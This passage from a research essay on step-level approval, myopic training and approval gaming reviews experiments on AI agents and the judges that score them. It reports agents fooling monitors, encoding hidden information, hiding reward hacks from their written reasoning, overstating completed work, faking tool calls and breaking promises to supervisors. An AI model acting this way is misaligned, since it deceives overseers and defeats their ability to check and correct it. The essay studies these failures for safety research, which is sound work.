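The monitor is a narrow version of step-level approval because it rated the summary immediately, but only for mentions of nationality. The agents satisfied it almost from the start, so training put little pressure on them to deceive it. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned points. The ordinary agents still encoded nationality in the summary instead of mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues think Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

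### A camera in a gridworld

The remaining environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points on every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to score only once. But the agent can block the camera's view of the hole with one box and then push both boxes in.

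This environment has no language model or human overseer. The researchers calculated approval from the future rewards of a policy that behaves as intended. An agent that optimized only one step ahead didn't block the camera, but agents with longer horizons did.

They then added random noise to the approval. With a lot of noise, the fully myopic agent often failed at the task, though a somewhat longer horizon could restore good performance without bringing back the hack. The failures resemble a mild form of approval gaming, because an agent that always picks the most approved move tends to pick moves whose approval the noise has inflated. But random noise has no pattern that carries over between situations, whereas human and model judges repeatedly overrate the same kinds of things. The experiment therefore probably understates what an agent could gain by learning a real judge's habits.

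Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction environment, in which two agents could earn more by taking turns to win at very low prices. The agents sometimes explored this collusion under ordinary training but never settled on it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

### When approval depends on what happens next

In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on results. After the agent wrote its summary, a frozen model made the loan decision, and the agent received that decision's score as its approval. Training was still myopic, but the agent again learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, which influenced the frozen model's decisions. The agent no longer had to coordinate with its own later actions, because the frozen model already responded to its wording in an exploitable way.

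This result conflicts with the shop experiments, where training assistants on ratings given after a simulated purchase improved their advice. The shop's customers made bad forecasts, but the simulated outcome accurately showed whether the product met their requirement. In the loan task, the outcome score itself was flawed because it rewarded decisions based on nationality. Showing an overseer the outcome corrects a bad forecast, but it gives the agent a reason to pursue that outcome if it looks better than it is.

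A real task can have both flaws. For example, an overseer may be unable to predict whether a software design will work and unable to tell whether the finished program is secure. Hindsight would then help with the first problem but give the agent an incentive to exploit the second.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main drawback |
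|---|---|
| Predicts how the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a successful hack and so recommend the action |
| Finishes the task in a simulation and uses the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
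| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | Gives incentives close to those of ordinary training |
| Uses the actual outcome | Becomes ordinary training |

The main MONA experiments used predictions of how useful an action would be if the agent continued. Hindsight simulation is closer to having the overseer finish the task in a simulation, because the customer decides what to buy and then learns what happened. For future superhuman systems, Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight combined with better oversight of individual steps. Their preference doesn't settle what the developer of a shopping assistant should do today, when false claims about a television may be a bigger problem than plans to manipulate the simulator.

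### Replacing exact approval with a learned judge

In the gridworld, the approval came from a policy known to behave well, which a real overseer wouldn't have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that policy with two small classifiers trained on sampled runs. One predicted the probability of the intended behavior and the other the probability of hacking, and the agent's approval was the difference between them.

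| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the figures for ordinary training and exact approval from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they aren't an independent replication. Only the learned-approval result is new, and it comes from a very small experiment. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run.

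The absence of hacking is therefore not very reassuring because, as Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The best run had an average return of −0.36, not far above the −0.50 that an agent would get by wandering for all 50 steps without scoring. Longer training might have produced a competent agent, a hacking agent or one that collects approval for useless moves. The low success rate could mean either that the agent was undertrained or that it had begun to exploit the classifiers' errors.

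The learned judge also had a classifier trained specifically to recognize hacking, an advantage that MONA isn't supposed to need. Heath's experiment still resembles step-level approval in that an imperfect learned model rated individual actions and the best run gave no credit for later rewards.

Scoring every step doesn't by itself make training myopic. In process supervision, a person or model rates each step of a solution, but developers may still use ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits early steps for later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues' agents learned multi-step hacks when trained this way. So if an agent learns to exploit a model that scores its steps, one has to check how training assigned credit before calling the exploit single-step approval gaming.

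Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath trained a language-model agent on a long task with step-level approval as its main reward, so their experiments don't show how often a capable agent would learn to fool a judge of its individual actions. Farquhar and colleagues recommend against using MONA for current systems, because it may reduce performance and they think developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking.

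### Judges that follow a rubric

Farquhar and colleagues suggest producing approval at scale by having a language model look for certain virtues in each step. They also suggest letting the agent explain why its action is a good idea, but warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a similar judge on chat answers. From a list of 3,602 values, they picked 20 that seemed especially likely to make a judge favor sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for these values, without mentioning sycophancy. Some rubrics rewarded it anyway. The rubric for social harmony, for instance, rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong."

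For each value, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with a rubric that emphasized the value and another copy with a rubric that favored its opposite. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and converts each reward r into an advantage:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

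Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the scores, can make a slight bias as influential as a large one. Suppose four answers are equally good, but the judge adds 0.1 points to the two that agree with the user. Then σ is 0.05, and the agreeing answers get an advantage of about +1 while the others get about −1. A bonus of a full point would give the same advantages. When answers also differ in quality, σ is larger and a slight bias has less influence.

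After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the emphasized values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of answers, compared with 36.93% for the models trained on their opposites. The difference of 2.95 percentage points is small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and was still growing, having been 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at 5.98 points.

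With a judge that had no particular value to promote, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 37.89%. Emphasizing the values raised it by about 2 points and emphasizing their opposites lowered it by about 1, so most of the inappropriate agreement was present whichever rubric the judge used.

These figures don't show how much sycophancy an ordinary rubric causes, because the researchers searched for values that would cause it. When they chose 20 values at random, the rubrics sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. The experiment also involved single chat answers rather than an agent's actions. It still resembles step-level approval because a model judged each output immediately, with no later outcome to correct the judge's mistakes.

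Some judges here had instructions to reward the wrong thing, whereas the customer in the shop erred because they didn't know the facts. Making a judge more knowledgeable would not fix a rubric with instructions to avoid corrections.

### What models believe about their graders

A model that has learned what graders tend to reward may be better at finding a particular judge's weaknesses. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. They studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

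They first gave copies of each version opposite beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents. One copy might learn that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and another copy would learn the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses double quotation marks, the measure is

$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit}R_{\text{grader wants double}}-\operatorname{logit}R_{\text{grader wants single}},\qquad \operatorname{logit}R=\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$$

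A positive value means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. Teaching both preferences at once is important because a model taught only the grader's preference might infer that users share it.

On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The corresponding measure changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

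Another test posed a more serious conflict, between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

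On the log-odds scale, the difference was about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task hardly changed its behavior. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise much more often.

Højmark and colleagues' result does not test step-level approval. They suspect that outcome-based reinforcement learning caused the increase, and they had no myopically trained version for comparison. They also measured reward seeking, which differs from approval gaming because a model can seek reward by meeting an accurate grader's criteria exactly.

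The results may also depend on the setting. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained on ratings may be most aware of what is rewarded in conversations, and a coding model of what is rewarded in coding tasks. An agent trained on step-level approval might similarly learn what its overseer likes to see in a step, but o3's behavior alone doesn't establish that.

### A penalty on written reasoning

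A judge can also teach a model to hide what it is doing. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. The run was small and not part of any production model.

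During the run, the model's use of terms related to hacking fell by 61%. But features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of hacks it didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the model was hacking more. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests the penalty caused the drop.

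The run also didn't test step-level approval, in which an overseer rates an action by how useful they expect it to be. The penalty discouraged the model from writing certain things. Google's comparison also varied whether the training could act on the reasoning, not whether it gave credit for later rewards.

However, myopic training might not have prevented this concealment. If one reward covers both the reasoning and the solution, the model benefits immediately from leaving a hack out of its reasoning. Removing the penalty would remove that incentive, but the reasoning might still be incomplete, since the loan agents concealed their use of nationality even when the monitor rewarded them for mentioning it.

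## What carries over from rated answers to approved steps

Without a direct test on long tasks, the case that an agent would learn to game step-level approval rests mostly on an argument from chat models:

1. Chat training and step-level approval both reward one output at a time, according to how good an overseer thinks it is.
2. Overseers make predictable mistakes.
3. The policy sometimes produces outputs that exploit those mistakes.
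4. Training makes these outputs more common when they earn more than honest work.

We should expect approval gaming on any kind of step for which all four premises hold. Each premise fails in some situations, so it is useful to identify where all four hold.

### One output, one judgment

The first premise follows from the formulas for single-step training. The main objection is that an agent's overseer, unlike a chat rater, may later see the damage from a bad step. If the agent deletes the wrong file at step 2, the overseer can see at step 3 that the file is missing.

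Once the overseer sees the damage, they can approve a repair, which helps finish the task. But the agent keeps the approval for step 2, which the overseer had to give in advance, and earns more approval for the repair. Unlike a frozen reward model, the overseer can become warier of similar deletions, but only if the mistake is discovered.

MONA's optional rewards from the environment also make it less like chat training, but only for steps that produce something testable. A plan or proposal usually can't be tested yet, so its reward comes entirely from approval.

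### Which mistakes matter

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether overseers' errors average out over thousands of judgments, as a developer might expect. They used a task where software can compute the correct score. A model explained why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request, and a perfect explanation named only the features of the request that decided the outcome. The researchers trained the model against several flawed judges and kept the exact score for comparison.

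| Flaw in the judge | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Ignores irrelevant features in the explanation | The judge's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67 |
| Checks only the stated decision | Nearly every explanation got full marks, so 137 of 150 training steps taught the model nothing |
| Makes random mistakes | The model learned less |
| Gets scores wrong but usually ranks explanations correctly | No harm |

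The true score rose to 0.87 with the exact judge. The model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features when the judge ignored them. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three had decided the case.

Because random errors mostly average out, the second premise needs to be narrower. It should require that the overseer overrate something the policy can produce by enough to rank it above better work. Human raters do this when they prefer agreement to correction, or when they approve wrong answers because they have too little time.

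Approval gaming can also occur when the overseer is a model. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions with a judge model that checked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger judges then graded the same answers. In 53,447 cases, the training judges gave credit that the whole panel rejected. These cases fell into three groups of similar size: the judge accepted part of what a criterion required, assumed something the answer never said, or accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. A strong training judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes as a weak one, but in nearly the same proportions. A coding agent could exploit any of them, for example by writing a plan that mentions a rollback procedure but never gives one.

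### Whether the policy finds the exploit

Training can only strengthen what the policy already does now and then, and this is the best reason to doubt the third premise. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, studied judges that accept absurd answers to math problems, such as a lone opening brace. For each trick, they calculated its exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times a$$

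Here N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of the policy's answers that use the trick, and a is the share of those answers that the judge accepts. With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 4% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time is rewarded about six times per step. A trick that is accepted 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers is rewarded about 0.7 times per step. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the main runs. The policy first exploited the trick with the highest exposure in all 12, but that trick also had the highest acceptance rate in only six of them.

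Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only when they planted the tricks in the policy's earlier training. Without planting, the policy used one of the tricks in 19 of 174,760 answers, and the runs showed no exploitation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* when they gave judges artificial biases. The policy never exploited two of the eight biases, probably because it so rarely did what those judges favored.

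Overstating one's work is much more common than answering with a brace. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of files. When an agent left at least one file completely unread, it claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap in its final report 80.4% of the time. The tasks were deliberately demanding, so this rate doesn't describe ordinary work. But in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from developers' real sessions and found a false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them.

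The two studies show that a developer who starts from a current model will probably have one that already overstates its work. They don't show that approval teaches agents to overstate, because the agents were reporting on finished work, their mix of training is unknown, and neither study tested what caused the false claims.

Policies may also learn to overstate early in training. Wang and colleagues' policies exploited a bias sooner when the favored feature tended to accompany good answers. On an instruction-following task, the policy began exploiting a bias toward certain words at step 116 and a bias toward self-praise at step 478. The words were slightly more common in successful answers, while self-praise was more common in failed ones. Good work often comes with a confident description, so a bias toward confidence should be closer to the bias toward certain words, though six exploited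 biases are not many to generalize from.

### When gaming beats honest work

By the covariance theorem, training makes a behavior more common when it correlates with higher reward. Training therefore reinforces outputs that fool the overseer only if they earn more reward than the policy's other outputs, and a capable agent may earn more by actually doing the task.

Lyu and colleagues' results support this objection. A trick gained ground only if the judge accepted it more often than the policy's average answer. On easy problems, judges other than the nearly unfoolable one accepted 61–67% of answers early in training, and no trick took hold. All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where they accepted 19–23%. The training algorithm widened the difference. It compared eight answers to the same problem, and if the judge accepts a share q of them, each accepted answer gets an advantage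 of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This is 1.87 when q is 20% and 0.70 when q is 64%, so a successful trick counts for much more when honest attempts usually fail.

I would therefore expect little gaming on routine steps.

Long tasks also contain steps where honest work often falls short. Smyth and colleagues point out that harder tasks take more effort to do, while claiming to have done them still takes little. They also report that OpenAI attributed false claims its o3 model made about its own actions to graders having rewarded attempts that looked successful.

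### A proposed database change

Suppose a coding agent proposes to add an index to a company's order database to speed up a slow report. An honest proposal says that the index should help, but that the agent hasn't tried it on a full-size copy and that it may block new orders for several minutes. The overseer gives this 0.7. An overstated proposal promises a fast report and no interruption. It earns 0.9 if nobody checks the promise and 0.2 if the overseer catches the problem. The figures are invented. If c is the chance of being caught, overstating pays when

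$$0.9(1-c)+0.2c>0.7,\qquad\text{that is, when } c<\tfrac{2}{7}\approx 29\%$$

The threshold moves with the rewards:

| Honest proposal | Overstated, unchecked | Overstated, caught | Overstating pays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 29% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 57% |

Raising the reward for an honest admission of doubt by 0.1 halves the threshold, which is a bigger effect than cutting the reward for a caught overstatement to zero. The last row is a harder task, where the best honest proposal is unimpressive and the overseer has to catch more than half of the overstatements.

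An average detection rate can be misleading. Suppose the overseer catches 90% of false claims about what the agent has already done but only 10% of false claims about what will happen next. If the two are equally common, the overseer catches half of them, well above 29%. But an overstated forecast still earns 0.83 on average, so training would teach the agent to describe its past work accurately and overstate what its plans will achieve.

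Yang and colleagues describe a real case much like this one. A user reported errors about missing database tables, and a coding agent added code that, it said, would make sure the tables existed before anything read them. The new code discarded every database command it was meant to run, because each one began with a comment. The user found this out after restarting the server and getting the same errors. An overseer who only read the proposal could easily have approved it.

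### How steps differ from answers

Approving a step nearly always involves predicting its effects, while only some chat answers are predictions. This tends to increase gaming, because the overseer can't check effects that haven't happened yet and, like the customers in the simulated shop, may have little to judge by except the agent's explanation.

However, actions leave logs and files. Smyth and colleagues could tell when agents falsely claimed to have completed a review because the tool records showed which files each agent had opened. An overseer can use such records without giving up foresight, since they cover what the agent has already done. But rating each step doesn't guarantee that anyone reads them. Smyth and colleagues note that what evidence a grader sees and how often it gives rewards are separate design choices.

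How an overseer uses the records also matters. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's earlier actions. It scored 93% on a measure that balances missed problems against false alarms. The same underlying model scored about 13 points lower when only asked to find unfaithful claims, even though it could search the same records. According to *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), judges that inspect the live environment give more precise rewards than judges that only read logs.

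Logs reduce gaming most when the agent can't edit them, but agents write part of the record themselves, which limits its value. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that an agent could satisfy a judge looking for repeated attempts at a fix by running the same test command several times. Its developers added automatic penalties for repeated and empty commands. Forgery is a more serious problem. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts. The investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

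The overseer can also be someone other than the user, which should reduce sycophancy if Shapira and colleagues are right that people judge worst when rating answers to their own prompts. But an overseer may also have a favorite plan, and an agent that receives thousands of judgments from one overseer can learn that overseer's preferences.

If the overseer is a model with a rubric, the effect could be stronger or weaker. A model can read every line of a log without getting tired, but its mistakes are consistent, which makes them easier to learn. Even a good judge can't enforce a criterion that the rubric leaves out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments with the strong training judge, rubric-based judges preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and less concise.

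Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI reviewers sometimes believed misleading write-ups by other AIs, occasionally even after being told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. This is one researcher's experience, mostly with two Claude models on unusually difficult tasks. An agent's explanation of a proposed step is also a write-up, so it could mislead a model overseer in the same way.

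If the rubric lets the agent decide where a step ends, the agent can game it in further ways. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that when the reward included an average over steps, models split simple operations into many tiny steps to increase the number of correct ones. Under another scoring rule, they put the whole solution into a single step.

Finally, developers can put more effort into each judgment, which tends to reduce gaming. Farquhar and colleagues suggest prediction markets, tournaments and even entire research projects as sources of approval, because training can use judgments that would take too long in live use. But one of Lyu and colleagues' small training runs used 76,800 rated answers, and at an hour each, rating them would take one person about 37 years of full-time work. Developers would probably collect fewer careful judgments and train a model to imitate them, which brings back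 the approximation errors of a reward model.

### What the argument predicts

Gaming should be most common in claims the overseer can't check before approving a step. The database example shows why, and Redwood Research's author saw overselling mostly on difficult tasks without easy automatic checks. *why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to fake success depended partly on its beliefs about oversight. Difficulty could explain some of this pattern, because tasks that are hard to check are often hard to do. A better test would be to train an agent on equally difficult steps and verify only certain kinds of claims. The prediction would be wrong if false claims increased as much among the verified kinds as among the rest.

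The gaming should mostly be overconfident forecasts and agreement with the overseer's stated expectations. Raters and reward models tend to favor both in chat answers. When agents are wrong about their own work, they also tend to overstate their success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents built or improved other agents, the record contradicted nine reports of completion and none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

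This prediction depends on what the overseer marks down. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose reward counted surface features and didn't penalize abstaining. The model became long-winded and stopped committing to answers. An overseer who punishes every failed promise and never punishes vagueness might get the same result. Researchers could test the prediction with an ordinary overseer by randomly varying the stated expectation while keeping the technical evidence the same. The prediction would fail if training made the agent's proposals no more likely to follow that expectation and its forecasts no more overconfident.

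Gaming can also grow while average quality improves. In a hypothetical set of 100 steps, training might raise the number of good steps from 50 to 65 and the number of poor steps that win approval from 10 to 20. Mahmoud and colleagues saw something similar with their weak judge. The stronger panel's scores rose a little and then leveled off, but the share of newly earned credits that the panel unanimously rejected climbed from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

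The claim is that undeserved approvals can increase while quality rises, so one run without such an increase wouldn't refute it. But if independent audits of many agents, including some with weak overseers, found no such increase in any of them, developers could treat rising quality as a sign that gaming was under control.

The last prediction is that the same bias can recur at every step without coordination between steps. One policy takes all the steps, so whatever makes it overstate one proposal will often make it overstate the next. If each step independently has a 10% chance of containing an overstatement, 88% of 20-step tasks will contain at least one. These errors all make the project look healthier than it is, so they don't partly cancel out as unrelated errors might. Later steps may also build on an earlier false claim because it is now part of the project's record.

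Overstatements repeated across many steps could look like a long scheme, even though no step was rewarded for preparing for another. Researchers could tell the difference by replacing the agent's earlier steps with honest ones and letting it continue. If the same bias acts separately at each step, the next proposal should still contain overstatements. If they disappeared, or appeared only where they set up a later reward, a repeated single-step bias would not be enough to explain them.

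### Why the effect sizes don't transfer

The size of an effect in a chat study, such as the rise from 12% to 68% in false claims about missing product features, is a poor guide to its size in another setting. Unlike the simulated customers in that study, an agent's overseer may have logs, a different rubric and no wish for any particular answer. In the database example, a 25% chance of being caught makes overstating worth 0.725, slightly more than honesty, while a 35% chance makes it worth 0.655. That ten-point difference in detection is enough to reverse the direction of the effect.

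Effect sizes can change even when the task and the judge's flaw stay the same. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated their experiment with different models, software and training settings. The true score fell in all ten repeat runs with the judge that ignored padding, and in seven by more than two standard errors, but the size of the drop did not replicate.

Some direct evidence links chat and agent behavior. *why do models task game* found that models that more often made up answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a fictional command-line tool, also cheated more often on agent tasks. The post calls this weak evidence of a general tendency, since developers who tolerate one fault may tolerate the other. A correlation across models also doesn't show how much a given amount of approval training would change any one of them.

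A developer can get more relevant numbers from the agent itself by measuring, before training, how often it overstates a step, how often the overseer approves those overstatements, and how often the overseer approves its honest proposals. Lyu and colleagues used similar measurements to predict which trick a policy would exploit first, and were right every time in six runs with only two planted tricks. Software could count their tricks because they were fixed strings, but counting overstated forecasts requires someone to find out what happened.
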